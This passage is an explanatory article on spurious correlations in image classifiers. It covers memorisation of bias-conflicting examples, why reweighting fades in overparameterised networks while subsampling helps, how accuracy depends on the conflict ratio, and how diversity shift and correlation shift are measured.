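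The spurious solution has the smaller weights, so training prefers it to the core one. In general, Sagawa and colleagues proved that some solution that ignores the core feature satisfies

‖w‖² ≤ c₁ + c₂·n_min/σ²,

while every solution that ignores the spurious feature satisfies

‖w‖² ≥ c₃·n/σ²,

where n_min is the number of bias-conflicting examples, n is the number of all examples, and c₁, c₂ and c₃ are positive constants. The price of relying on the spurious feature grows with the number of exceptions, and the price of relying on the core feature grows with the size of the whole training set.

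Their main theorem also covers solutions that mix the two features. The max-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least two thirds if at most one example in 2,001 conflicts with the bias, the spurious feature is clean enough, and N is large enough. A reweighted model without the noise values can keep this error below one quarter. The conflict ratio of 0.05% is a tenth of the lowest ratio in the experiments of Lee and colleagues, so the theorem alone doesn't show that the usual benchmarks are affected. The simulations are better evidence that they are, because they use a ratio of 10%.

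The more serious limitation is the assumption that the core feature is noisier than the spurious one. In Waterbirds, a bird's shape determines its label, so a good enough bird classifier would not need to memorise any examples. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the same harm might occur when an accurate core classifier exists but needs larger weights. Nagarajan and colleagues and Puli and colleagues studied such cases, where the core feature always predicted the label but using it required larger weights.

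### Why extra weight stops helping

The large models in these experiments did badly even though the reweighted loss gave every group equal importance. The shape of the cross-entropy loss explains why. When an example's margin m is large, its loss is close to e⁻ᵐ. Giving the example a weight v makes this

v·e⁻ᵐ = e^−(m − ln v),

so the weight has the same effect as lowering the margin by ln v. For a weight of 62, that is about 4.1. Early in training, when margins are near zero, this is a large difference. But once the model classifies every training example correctly, it can always reduce the loss further by increasing all the margins. They grow without limit while ln v stays fixed, and the weight gradually stops mattering.

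Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, give a simpler argument. Giving an example a weight of 62 is equivalent to including 62 copies of it. The max-margin boundary depends only on where the points are, so extra copies don't change it. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, analyze the effect formally.

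Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs and weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights clearly affected predictions at first, but after 1,000 passes through the data, the share of test images classified as dogs had no clear relation to the class weights. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on a test image, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point. The first figure is slightly inflated because it uses majority votes over nine runs, but the weights seem to have mattered no more than the random starting point.

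Changing the weights during training does not avoid the problem. Group DRO, the method from the original Waterbirds paper, keeps increasing the weight of whichever group has the highest loss. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves that a broad class of such methods reaches the same solution as ERM if training continues until the loss is zero. For linear models with a squared loss, the proof is short. Every training step adds some combination of the training inputs to the model's parameters. When there are more parameters than examples and the inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination fits all the labels exactly, so every weighting scheme that reaches zero loss ends at that solution. The paper extends the result to extremely wide networks.

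Weights may still help large models if the loss is changed. Wang and colleagues attribute the failure of weighting to the exponential tail of cross-entropy. If the loss instead falls like 1/m, where m is the margin, a weight v gives v/m = 1/(m/v), which divides the margin by v. This effect does not become negligible as margins grow, as a fixed shift would. On an unbalanced version of CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, their reweighted loss consistently beat reweighted cross-entropy, by up to 9% in test accuracy. These results are compatible with the proof for the squared loss, because a model can bring that loss to zero with finite margins.

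### Why discarding examples helps

Unlike reweighting, discarding majority examples removes points from the data, so it can move the max-margin boundary. In the worked example above, suppose we keep all 50 bias-conflicting examples but only 50 of the 950 aligned ones. The spurious solution still has to memorise the same 50 exceptions, so its ‖w‖² is still 201. The core solution has a tenth as many examples to fit, so its ‖w‖² falls from about 460 to about 46, and training now favours the core feature.

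Sagawa and colleagues found the same pattern in their image experiments. They cut every group to the size of the smallest one, which left less than 5% of the training images in each dataset. Larger models then did better both on the worst group and on average. On CelebA, a large network trained this way had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the small reweighted network. Their average errors were nearly the same (11.1% and 11.3%). The best ERM network had an average error of 4.6%, so the gain on the worst group came with a higher average error.

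Byrd and Lipton had seen a similar difference between the two approaches. When they removed part of one class, the network predicted the other class more often, and reweighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance.

### Early stopping and regularisation

Weights may take a long time to lose their effect, and they can still help if training ends before then. When Byrd and Lipton trained BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases, models with extreme weights needed more than 100 passes through the data to settle. Practitioners usually stop after three or four, so good results from reweighting in ordinary use don't contradict the theory.

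L2 regularisation, a penalty on the squared size of the network's weights, works similarly because it stops margins from growing without limit. Byrd and Lipton found that it restored part of the effect of the example weights. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training but does not penalise large network weights, did not restore it. They object that practitioners must then adjust an unrelated setting to get the weighting they asked for.

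The penalty also has to be strong. Zhai and colleagues proved that regularisation makes little difference unless it noticeably worsens the fit to the training data. Experiments by Sagawa and colleagues agree with this. When they raised the penalty on CelebA from 0.0001 to 0.1, their large reweighted networks no longer fitted every training example and worst-group error fell, though a small network still did best. On Waterbirds, strong regularisation let the larger models do better than the smaller ones.

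Without reweighting, regularisation did not help at any strength tested. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) offers a possible reason. It shows that, under certain conditions, the regularisation strength that minimises ordinary test loss leaves the model partly reliant on the spurious feature, because that feature improves predictions as long as the correlation holds. Someone who tunes the penalty on a validation set with the same bias as the training set would therefore have no reason to remove this reliance.

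Giving bias-conflicting examples more weight can also make memorisation worse when there are very few of them. Arora and Mazumder (2023), in *Hybrid Sample Synthesis-based Debiasing of Classifier in Limited Data Setting*, cut Colored MNIST to 3,000 images, only 30 of which were bias-conflicting at a conflict ratio of 1%. Like Lee and colleagues, they worry that a network may overfit to so few images. In their experiments with small datasets, existing debiasing methods did about as badly as standard training.

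### When larger models do better

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about size. They trained image and language networks of many sizes, some from random weights and some from pretrained ones. Increasing the size never clearly raised the worst-group error. On Waterbirds, a pretrained ResNet-152 had a worst-group error about 18% lower than a pretrained ResNet-18. Larger pretrained models also did better on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, but size made little difference on CelebA. Networks trained from random weights did not improve with size.

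The two studies differ mainly in their training loss. Pham and colleagues used ERM because they were studying cases where nobody has group labels. Sagawa and colleagues used the reweighted loss, and their own ERM models did badly at every size. A small model does better than a large one when reweighting gives the minority examples more influence on training and the small model cannot memorise them. Under ERM, the small model does not have this advantage.

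The two research groups also changed model size in different ways. In the Waterbirds experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, every model received the same fixed image features, and a larger model only had more random combinations of them to use in fitting the training set. A deeper pretrained network may also have better features for recognising birds. When Pham and colleagues repeated the fixed-feature experiment with ERM, worst-group error on Waterbirds fell at first but then stayed at about 50%. This suggests that the gains came from pretraining rather than from size alone, although they left the effect of pretraining to future work.

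### Recent work on memorisation

Later studies have tried to locate memorisation inside the network. In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, You, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and zeroed up to three of its channels, choosing the ones with the largest gradients for each group. Training accuracy changed by up to 11.96 points for a minority group, but by at most 2.15 for a majority group. They conclude that a few "critical neurons" store the minority examples. In further tests, changing these channels lowered minority-group training accuracy while test accuracy stayed fairly stable, as one would expect if the channels held memorised details.

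The evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests, because this network had not fitted the minority groups. In training, it correctly classified only 47.8% of the landbirds on water and 69.6% of the waterbirds on land. With accuracy so close to half, many images probably lie near the decision boundary, where almost any damage to the network would change their predicted labels. The largest shift also involved only 22 of the 184 landbirds on water. Still, training accuracy was about 12 points higher than test accuracy for both minority groups, and less than 1.5 points higher for the majority groups, so the network had memorised some examples.

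Whether reducing memorisation improves worst-group accuracy is harder to establish. Bayat and colleagues' training method uses a helper network's predictions on examples the helper has not seen and so cannot have memorised. The method adds the logarithms of these predicted probabilities to the main network's outputs during training, which emphasises examples the helper gets wrong. On Waterbirds, self-influence fell and became similar across groups, and worst-group accuracy reached 88.1%, compared with 72.6% for ERM. But the method also emphasises the bias-conflicting examples, so the gain could have come from that emphasis or from reduced memorisation. Wang and colleagues argue that the effect of adding to a network's outputs fades during training, as the effect of weighting examples does, and Bayat and colleagues do stop training early.

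Some memorisation is harmless. In a separate experiment, Bayat and colleagues fitted a curve to points with noisy target values. When each example's unique details were weak, the model learned the true curve and used the details only to fit the noise, which barely harmed its predictions for new points. When the details were ten times stronger, the model relied on them instead of learning the full curve. In a biased dataset, memorising a mislabelled image can therefore be harmless, but memorising a waterbird on land can be harmful because the network could have used that image to learn about shape.

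That distinction matters for deciding which examples to keep. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) found that common scores for selecting informative training examples depend largely on the spurious feature. An ordinary bird can therefore look difficult because its background is unusual, while a bird that is hard to recognise looks easy because its background matches. Their score measures the difficulty of the core and spurious features separately. They report that standard training on the examples it selects, sometimes only 10% of the original data, outperforms leading debiasing methods.

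## How many bias-conflicting examples are enough, and what if there are none?

Memorisation is a problem of finite data, and collecting enough photographs of the same kind would solve it if every photograph showed the bird clearly. When some do not, the background helps to identify the bird, and a model trained for average accuracy should use the background however much data it has. How heavily it should do so depends on the conflict ratio.

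### The best rule with unlimited data

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, use a model in which each example has a core attribute and a spurious one, each either +1 or −1. The core attribute always equals the label. The classifier sees only a noisy measurement of each attribute, which is normally distributed with mean +μ or −μ and standard deviation σ. The *separability* of a feature is m = (μ/σ)², which is larger for cleaner features. When m = 2, a threshold halfway between the two means classifies the attribute correctly in Φ(√2) = 92.1% of cases, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

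A linear rule adds the two measurements together. Multiplying each by μ/σ² gives it a mean of ±m and a variance of m. Let m₁ belong to the core feature, m₂ to the spurious one, and let τ be the weight on the spurious measurement relative to the core one. On bias-aligned examples the two measurements pull the same way, so the sum has a mean of m₁ + τm₂ in the direction of the correct label. On bias-conflicting examples they pull against each other, and the mean is m₁ − τm₂. The variance is m₁ + τ²m₂ in both cases. The accuracy on a group is therefore

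Φ((m₁ ± τm₂) / √(m₁ + τ²m₂)),

with a plus sign for aligned examples and a minus sign for conflicting ones.

If the two labels are equally common and a share p of the examples of each is bias-aligned, the conditions that Pan and colleagues derive for the best average accuracy reduce to

(1 + τ) / (1 − τ) = [p / (1 − p)] × exp(−2τm₁m₂ / (m₁ + τ²m₂)).

Solving this for m₁ = m₂ = 2 gives the following values.

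| Conflict ratio | τ | Aligned examples | Conflicting examples | Average on data with this ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 92.1% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| 10% | 0.39 | 96.7% | 78.7% | 94.9% |
| 5% | 0.55 | 97.3% | 70.9% | 96.0% |
| 2% | 0.75 | 97.6% | 60.9% | 96.9% |
| 1% | 0.86 | 97.7% | 55.8% | 97.3% |
| 0.5% | 0.93 | 97.7% | 52.9% | 97.5% |
| 0% | 1 | 97.7% | 50.0% | 97.7% |

At a ratio of 5%, the spurious measurement alone would predict the label correctly 87.9% of the time, which is worse than the core measurement alone. Using both raises accuracy to 96.0%, because the background often corrects the prediction when the bird is misread, but accuracy on the conflicting examples falls by 21 points. The rule is the best linear one for the whole distribution, and there are no individual examples to memorise, so this drop isn't caused by a fault in training. A bigger sample with the same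 ratio would lead to the same rule.

The result depends on the core feature being noisy. If both features have m = 8, so that each measurement alone reads its attribute correctly 99.8% of the time, the best rule classifies 99.0% of conflicting examples correctly at a ratio of 5% and 96.7% at a ratio of 0.5%. Better measurements of the core feature can therefore help as much as more conflicting examples, at least in this model. Giving the groups equal weight also works. Because the two classes overlap, no linear rule reaches zero training error, so the weights keep the effect they would lose in a network that fits every example. With unlimited data, reweighting gives the rule in the top row of the table.

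The noise in real core features is harder to measure. Pan and colleagues estimated m₁ for four datasets and got about 2.1 for a variant of Waterbirds, 1.9 for a subset of CelebA, 1.0 for a subset of CivilComments and 0.6 for photographs of cars pasted onto new backgrounds. The first two are close to the value of 2 in the worked example, and the others are well below it. Pan and colleagues got these estimates by fitting the accuracy formula to a trained network's results on the four groups, so any shortcoming in what the network learned counts as noise in the feature. A person who knows birds would presumably get a much higher m₁ from the same bird photographs.

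### Measured accuracy at each conflict ratio

Experiments with real networks show a similar decline. Lee and colleagues trained standard networks at four conflict ratios, and Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2022) repeated the measurements on the same datasets in *SelecMix*. The datasets are Colored MNIST, where the spurious feature is colour, Corrupted CIFAR-10, where it is image corruption, and BFFHQ, a set of face photographs. In BFFHQ, the label is whether the person is young or old, and nearly all the young people in the training set are women and nearly all the old ones are men.

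| Dataset and study | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, Lee and colleagues | 35.2% | 52.1% | 65.9% | 82.2% |
| Colored MNIST, Hwang and colleagues | 35.7% | 50.5% | 65.4% | 82.1% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues | 23.1% | 25.8% | 30.1% | 39.4% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, Hwang and colleagues | 23.3% | 26.1% | 31.0% | 42.0% |
| BFFHQ, Lee and colleagues | 56.9% | – | – | – |
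| BFFHQ, Hwang and colleagues | 56.2% | – | – | – |

The two studies agree closely, so the figures for standard training are fairly dependable. The datasets are not comparable, though. The first two have ten classes and test sets without the correlation, so guessing would score 10%. BFFHQ has two classes, and its test set contains only young men and old women. A network that used only gender would score zero on it, so one that scores 57% is using age a good deal.

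Even 5% is not enough on either of the ten-class datasets. Nam and colleagues trained networks on unbiased versions, and these scored 96.4% on Colored MNIST and 80.0% on Corrupted CIFAR-10. They used a different set of corruptions from Lee and colleagues, so the CIFAR-10 comparison is rough, but that difference can't explain a gap of about 40 points. Going from 0.5% to 5% adds 47 points on Colored MNIST but only 16 to 19 on Corrupted CIFAR-10, where the objects are much harder to recognise, so no single ratio could be enough for both.

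### Ratio, number and variety

In the Gaussian model only the ratio matters. In an ordinary training set of fixed size, a higher ratio also brings more conflicting examples and more variety among them, such as thick, thin, slanted or badly scrawled digits. Lee and colleagues separated the two effects by controlling the makeup of each training batch of 256 images. They drew the conflicting images either from a dataset with a 5% conflict ratio or from one with 1%, which has a fifth as many different ones. They independently set the share of conflicting images in every batch to either half or about 1%, which is two images.

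| Source of conflicting images | Share of each batch | Colored MNIST | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% dataset | 50% | 83.8% | 47.0% |
| 1% dataset | 50% | 67.2% | 33.1% |
| 5% dataset | 1% | 78.0% | 36.7% |
| 1% dataset | 1% | 49.9% | 24.0% |

On both datasets, two images per batch from the varied source did better than 128 per batch from the narrow one. On the digits, ordinary training at 5% scored 82.2%. Showing the same conflicting images a fifth as often lowered the score to 78.0%, and replacing them with the smaller set at that reduced frequency lowered it to 49.9%. So of the 32 points that a network loses when the ratio falls from 5% to 1%, about 4 come from seeing conflicting images less often and about 28 from having fewer different ones. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, the corresponding losses are about 3 and 13 points. The digit score of 78.0% varied by 6 points between runs,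 so the exact split is uncertain, but only a far larger error would make the loss from frequency exceed the loss from variety.

The Gaussian account probably doesn't fully explain this, because in that account a fixed share of conflicting examples always gives the same rule. The memorisation account fits much better. A network can memorise thirty scrawled sevens, but three hundred are easier to fit by learning what a seven looks like. Frequency still matters. Raising the share of conflicting examples from 1% to 50% with the narrow source added 17 points on the digits and 9 on the objects, so repeating the few available examples is worthwhile when you can't get new ones.

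Someone with a labelling budget should therefore look for conflicting examples that differ from each other. Fifty photographs of one gull on one lawn would raise a bird dataset's conflict ratio without adding much that a network could learn from.

### Adding a few uncorrelated examples

In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) took six image datasets, started with data in which the spurious feature completely determined the label, and added N examples in which the two were independent. Some datasets were artificial, such as dSprites, where the label is a shape and each shape had its own colour in the correlated data. Others were real, such as Camelyon17, where the label is whether a tissue image shows a tumour. In the correlated part of Camelyon17, every image from three of the hospitals showed healthy tissue and every image from the other two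 showed a tumour.

N is larger than the number of bias-conflicting examples because the added images pair shape and colour independently, and some pairs match the training pattern by chance. With three shapes and three colours, a third of the added images match, so N = 30 would supply about 20 conflicting images. Wiles and colleagues drew a new set of added images for each of five runs, a sensible precaution when the result may depend on which few examples are sampled.

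Their baseline was stronger than ordinary ERM because it sampled rare combinations of label and spurious feature more often. Several techniques improved on it across the values of N they tried. The most consistent was *learned augmentation*, in which an image-translation network learns to change the spurious feature without altering the rest of the image, for example by turning a red heart blue. They then trained the classifier on the translated images, with every colour equally likely for every shape. Random crops and colour changes also helped in most cases, as did pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, though pretraining did not help on Camelyon17.

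The success of translation is consistent with what Lee and colleagues found about variety. Giving extra weight to a single blue heart is like showing the network the same heart many times, whereas a working translator turns thousands of red hearts into blue ones with different sizes and positions. However, translation needs a label for the spurious feature of every image, and Wiles and colleagues point out that the quality of the generated images limits its value.

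They also chose each method's settings by accuracy on validation data with the same bias as the training set, so the comparison may understate how well some methods could perform with a better validation set.

### How balanced do the groups have to be?

At the other extreme, a data collector might aim for four groups of equal size. Pan and colleagues tested whether this is necessary. They scored each training mix by the average of the four group accuracies, which equals accuracy on a balanced test set. In the Gaussian model with m₁ = m₂ = 2, training on equal groups gives 92.1%. They also tried 49 values for each of three quantities: the share of positive labels and, within each label, the share of aligned examples. Of these 117,649 mixes, the best tenth all scored at least 91.8%.

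No mix can beat equal groups in this model, because the best linear rule for balanced data is by definition the best one on a balanced test. But some very unequal mixes do equally well. Suppose that 45% of the images show waterbirds on water, 45% show landbirds on water, and 5% show each kind of bird on land. The groups differ in size by a factor of nine, yet the background is useless for predicting the label, so the best rule gives it no weight (τ = 0) and scores 92.1% on every group. The background and label must be unrelated in the data, and equal group sizes are one way to achieve that.

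The finding does not help someone whose dataset is simply biased. If the two labels are equally common and equally biased, average accuracy stays above 91.8% only until the conflict ratio falls to about 35%. At a ratio of 25%, the average is 91.1% and accuracy on conflicting examples is 87.1%. Pan and colleagues accept that more balance is generally better in a case of pure spurious correlation.

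Experiments with real networks tested 343 mixes of each dataset. On the Waterbirds variant, equal groups gave 95.3% and the best tenth of the mixes gave between 95.9% and 96.6%. Picking the best of 343 results favours lucky runs, and luck alone might produce a difference of about one point. Repeating the top mixes with three random seeds gave averages between 95.4% and 96.5%, so these mixes do seem at least as good as equal groups.

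The clearest practical use is deciding how many images to discard. One of their training sets had groups of 1,124, 28, 6,404 and 1,444 images. Cutting every group to the size of the smallest would leave 112 images. Pan and colleagues instead followed the gradient of the predicted accuracy to a target mix and kept 190, 28, 209 and 27, four times as many images in total. This mix almost exactly matches the pattern of the example above, with one background far more common than the other but about equally common for both labels. The network trained on these images scored 90.1% on average and 84.8% on the worst group.

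It is unclear how much of that is an improvement, because Pan and colleagues report an average accuracy of 77.7% and a worst-group accuracy of 83.7% for the 112 images. These cannot both be right, since the worst group cannot do better than the average of all groups. The oversampling comparison does not have this problem. Repeating images to make the groups equal gave a worst-group accuracy of 36.6%, and repeating them to reach the target mix gave 54.1%. Both are far below the result of discarding images, which is consistent with the earlier evidence that copies do little for a network able to memorise them.

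### When no example conflicts

Suppose every waterbird in the training set is on water and every landbird is on land. One person wants a classifier for birds and another wants one for backgrounds. Both would submit the same photographs with the same labels, so a training method that receives nothing else must return the same model to both. When that model classifies a photograph of a waterbird in a forest, its answer is right for exactly one of them, so its accuracies on the two tasks always add up to 100% on such images.

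More data of the same kind cannot help, and neither can a cleverer loss function, unless it adds an assumption about which feature people usually mean. Wiles and colleagues kept N at one or more because the correct label is ill-defined when N is zero. Hwang and colleagues similarly argue that finding the spurious feature requires either further assumptions or data from varied conditions. In the last row of the table, which shows the Gaussian model with equally clean features, both features get the same weight and accuracy on conflicting examples is at chance.

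In principle, a single conflicting example is enough to break the tie between the two rules. If 1% of the labels are wrong, a waterbird on land with the label "waterbird" favours the bird over the background by 99 to 1, and a second one raises the odds to 9,801 to 1. Yet the network on Colored MNIST had roughly 300 conflicting images at a ratio of 0.5% and still scored only about 35%. The calculation compares two rules that are already known, whereas the network also has to learn the shape of a seven, and training does little to push it towards that while colour predicts nearly every label.

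Many debiasing methods don't help when there are no bias-conflicting examples, because they work by increasing the influence of the ones they find. For example, SelecMix (Hwang et al.) blends pairs of images that have the same label but different spurious features, or different labels but the same spurious feature. Every such pair contains at least one bias-conflicting image, so a fully biased dataset has no pairs to blend.

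Duboudin and colleagues, in *Look Beyond Bias with Entropic Adversarial Data Augmentation*, argue that the situation is less hopeless than this suggests, because a biased image usually still contains the core feature. For example, a picture of a waterbird on a lake still shows the bird. They built three artificial benchmarks with different kinds of shortcut and no bias-conflicting examples, and found that existing methods did poorly on them. Their own method trains a second network to alter each image until a classifier can no longer predict its class, while preserving as much of the image as possible. Ideally this destroys the shortcut and leaves the core feature for another classifier to learn.

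The method avoids the ambiguity by assuming that the feature a classifier tends to rely on is the spurious one. On Colored MNIST, this is true if the task is to name the digit, but if the task is to name the colour, the method would remove the information needed to answer. In SelecMix, Hwang and colleagues make a similar assumption, that spurious features are easier to learn. They warn that SelecMix could make a model more biased where the assumption fails, and that nobody has a reliable way to tell in advance whether it will. They also acknowledge that their own datasets satisfy it by construction.

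### Bringing in outside information

If someone already knows that the background is irrelevant, the simplest way to use that knowledge is to edit the images. They can cut out the birds and paste them onto other backgrounds, as Sagawa and colleagues did to create Waterbirds, but this requires an outline of every bird. Changing colours at random takes less work, but it treats colour as irrelevant. Wiles and colleagues found random colour changes essential on two datasets of coloured objects and harmful on Camelyon17, where the colour of the stained tissue presumably carries information about the tumour. Such edits depend on judging correctly which features are irrelevant, and Lee and colleagues object that they address only biases that somebody has already identified.

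Translating images between values of the spurious feature runs into the original ambiguity too, although it seems like a more general solution. A translator learns what "blue" means from the blue images. If all of them are ellipses, it may turn a red heart into a blue ellipse, and nothing in the data shows that this is a mistake. A few uncorrelated examples, or a translator trained on another dataset where colour and shape vary independently, would resolve the ambiguity.

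*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), by Yoonho Lee, Yao and Finn, presents DivDis, a different approach that postpones the choice between features. Besides the biased training set, it needs a pool of unlabelled images in which the correlation is broken, and labels for a handful of those images. In the first stage, a network with several output heads is trained so that every head classifies the biased data correctly. At the same time, a penalty on the *mutual information* between the heads' predictions discourages them from agreeing on the unlabelled pool. Mutual information measures how much one prediction reveals about another. If two heads both used the background, they would always agree, and with two equally common classes their mutual information would be one bit, the maximum. If one used the background and the other the bird, it would be zero, provided all four groups were equally common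 in the pool.

In the second stage, a person labels a few images on which the heads disagree and keeps the head that gets them right. As in the 99-to-1 calculation, the rules already exist, so a label or two can decide between them. Getting the network to learn the second feature is harder, and the unlabelled images provide the training signal for that.

The method is also most vulnerable to problems with the pool. If the pool too contains only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, a head that uses the bird and a head that uses the background cannot disagree on it, and the penalty will push the heads towards some other difference. If the correlation is weaker in the pool but present, the predictions of these two heads are also correlated, so the penalty discourages this pair. A photograph also has more than two features, so a small set of heads may not include one that uses the feature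 the person has in mind.

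## How does this differ from generalising to an unseen domain?

In Waterbirds, the training and test images show the same kinds of scenery. Only the relation between scenery and bird changes. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water, compared with half in the test set. *Domain generalisation* instead means training a model on several domains so that it works on one that was not in the training data. With the PACS image collection, for example, a network can be trained to name animals and objects in photographs, paintings and cartoons, then tested on sketches. Sketches are difficult because the network was not trained on any, even if the style of an image does not predict its label at all.

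The evidence in the training data differs too. A waterbird on land shows directly that the background can mislead. In domain generalisation, no training image shows a sketched dog, but the three known styles show that a dog keeps its outline when the style changes, and the network has to extend this to sketches.

Both tasks are examples of what statisticians call *covariate shift*. The mix of pictures changes between training and test, but p(y | x) stays fixed, because a bird expert who sees the whole picture would label it the same way in training and at test. The tasks differ when you consider the spurious features alone.

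### Diversity shift and correlation shift

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, gave each kind of change a formula. Let p stand for probabilities in the training data and q for those in the test data, and let z be a value of the features that do not determine the label, such as a background or a drawing style. The set S contains the values that occur in only one of the two datasets, and T contains those that occur in both. Then

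diversity shift = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz

correlation shift = ½ ∫_T √(p(z)·q(z)) Σ_y |p(y | z) − q(y | z)| dz.

For a feature with a few separate values, the integrals are ordinary sums.

In the diversity formula, either p(z) or q(z) is zero, so |p(z) − q(z)| is how common the value is in the dataset that has it. The diversity shift is therefore the average of the share of training data whose values are missing from the test data and the share of test data whose values are missing from the training data. In the sketch task both shares are 100%, so the diversity shift is 1. Because values missing from the test data also count, a model trained on equal numbers of photographs and sketches and tested only on photographs faces a diversity shift of 0.25, although the test contains no new kind of image.

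In the correlation formula, the sum over labels measures how much the label probabilities for a given z differ between the two datasets. It is 0 if the probabilities are the same and 2 if the datasets share no labels for that z. The square root gives little weight to values of z that are rare in either dataset.

The restriction to shared values is necessary. Chen and Xia (2026) point out in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that p(y | z) has no definite value for any z absent from the training data, so any average over such values is arbitrary. Their alternative pairs training inputs with nearby test inputs and compares the labels within each pair. This works without any overlap, but it depends on how distance is measured. If photographs of dogs lie closer to sketches of horses than to sketches of dogs, the labels will appear to have changed when they have not.

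### Colored MNIST by hand and by estimate

In the two-class version of Colored MNIST, half of the digits are red and half are green. Suppose the colour agrees with the label in 10% of the training images and 90% of the test images. (An agreement of 10% is as useful to a network as 90%, because the network can predict the opposite label.) Both colours occur in both datasets, so the diversity shift is 0. For red, the square root is √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5, and the probability of each label changes by 0.8, so red contributes 0.5 × (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.8. Green contributes the same amount. The correlation shift is half of the total, which is 0.8.

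Nobody has a list of feature values for real photographs, so Ye and colleagues estimate the shifts in four steps:

1. They train a network to guess whether an image comes from the training or the test data. It compresses the image to eight numbers and makes its guess from these and the label. It needs the label because both datasets contain the same colours equally often, and only the pairing of colour and label gives the source away.
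2. They estimate how densely each dataset fills the space of the eight numbers, by placing a small bump on every data point and adding the bumps up.
3. They assign points to S where either density is almost zero, and to T where both are clearly above zero.
4. They evaluate the two formulas at 10,000 randomly drawn points and average the results.

With the training agreement fixed at 0.1, the method gives the following values.

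| Agreement in test data | Correlation shift by the formula | Estimated correlation shift | Estimated diversity shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The estimates follow the right order but are 10% to 20% too low, perhaps because the bumps blur the two colours together.

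The estimates also depend on the network. Ye and colleagues report no significant difference between architectures, with p = 0.66 for their smallest network against a ResNet-18. A t-test gives that figure if it mixes the near-zero diversity estimates with the correlation estimates. Over five splits of the data, the correlation estimates alone ranged from 0.77 to 0.83 for the smallest network and from 0.58 to 0.68 for the ResNet-18. On PACS, some networks produced diversity estimates above 1, which the formula rules out, including one of 2.68. The method seems good enough to tell which shift dominates a dataset, but its exact values mean little. It also needs labelled test data, so it can't identify a shift in advance.

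Even an exact value would be a poor measure of how hard the task is, as Ye and colleagues caution. In the ten-class Colored MNIST of Lee and colleagues, where colour and digit are unrelated at test time, the formula gives 0.9 minus the conflict ratio, which is 0.895 at a ratio of 0.5% and 0.85 at 5%. These shifts are almost the same, but standard training scored 35% at the lower ratio and 82% at the higher one. The formula compares probabilities and hardly reflects the number or variety of conflicting examples.

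### Three shifts or four

Two other schemes classify these shifts differently. Wiles and colleagues treat an image as the product of a set of attributes, one of which is the label, and assume that every combination is equally common at test time. In a *spurious correlation*, attributes are related in training. In *low-data drift*, some attribute value is much rarer in training than at test, and *unseen data shift* is the extreme case where that value never occurs in training. With label y and one nuisance attribute a, spurious correlation concerns p(y | a), and the other two concern p(a).

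Yang and colleagues have four categories: spurious correlations, attribute imbalance, class imbalance and attribute generalisation. The table compares the schemes.

| What the training data lack | Ye and colleagues | Wiles and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence of label and spurious feature | Correlation shift | Spurious correlation | Spurious correlations |
| Enough examples of some feature value | Neither shift | Low-data drift | Attribute imbalance |
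| Any example of some feature value | Diversity shift | Unseen data shift | Attribute generalisation |
| Enough examples of some label | Removed by reweighting | Low-data drift in the label | Class imbalance |
| Any example of some value with a given label | Correlation shift | Spurious correlation | Spurious correlations and attribute generalisation |

The schemes agree on the tasks that opened this section but disagree on the second row. If 1% of the training images and half of the test images show water, and water doesn't help predict the kind of bird in either set, both of Ye's formulas give zero. A network may still do badly on images with water because it saw so few of them in training.

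The last row describes a training set with no bias-conflicting examples. It contains both waterbirds and land, but never together. Yang and colleagues' measure of attribute generalisation covers this case because it applies whenever a test group is absent from training. Wiles and colleagues require the attribute value itself to be missing, which excludes this case.

Yang and colleagues' definitions also don't fully match their measurements. Under their formula, Waterbirds would not count as having a spurious correlation, because the background adds nothing once the bird's shape is known. In practice, they measure the mutual information between label and attribute without the core feature, scaled so that 1 means a perfect correlation. For imbalance, they use a scaled entropy in which 1 means perfectly even. The Waterbirds training set scores 0.67 for correlation, 0.82 for the evenness of its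 backgrounds and 0.78 for the evenness of its labels. They list Waterbirds under three of their four categories.

### Rare values

A bias-conflicting example has a rare combination of feature values, which is easy to confuse with having a rare value. In the Waterbirds training set, for example, waterbirds on land are rare, but land is the background in 3,554 of the 4,795 images.

The definition of diversity shift works poorly for values that really are rare. Suppose a network trains on photographs and must classify sketches, so the diversity shift is 1. Adding one sketch per million photographs to the training data hardly prepares the network any better, but it moves sketches from S to T, which lowers the diversity shift to 0.5. The correlation shift stays close to zero because the square root in its definition gives sketches a weight of only 0.001.

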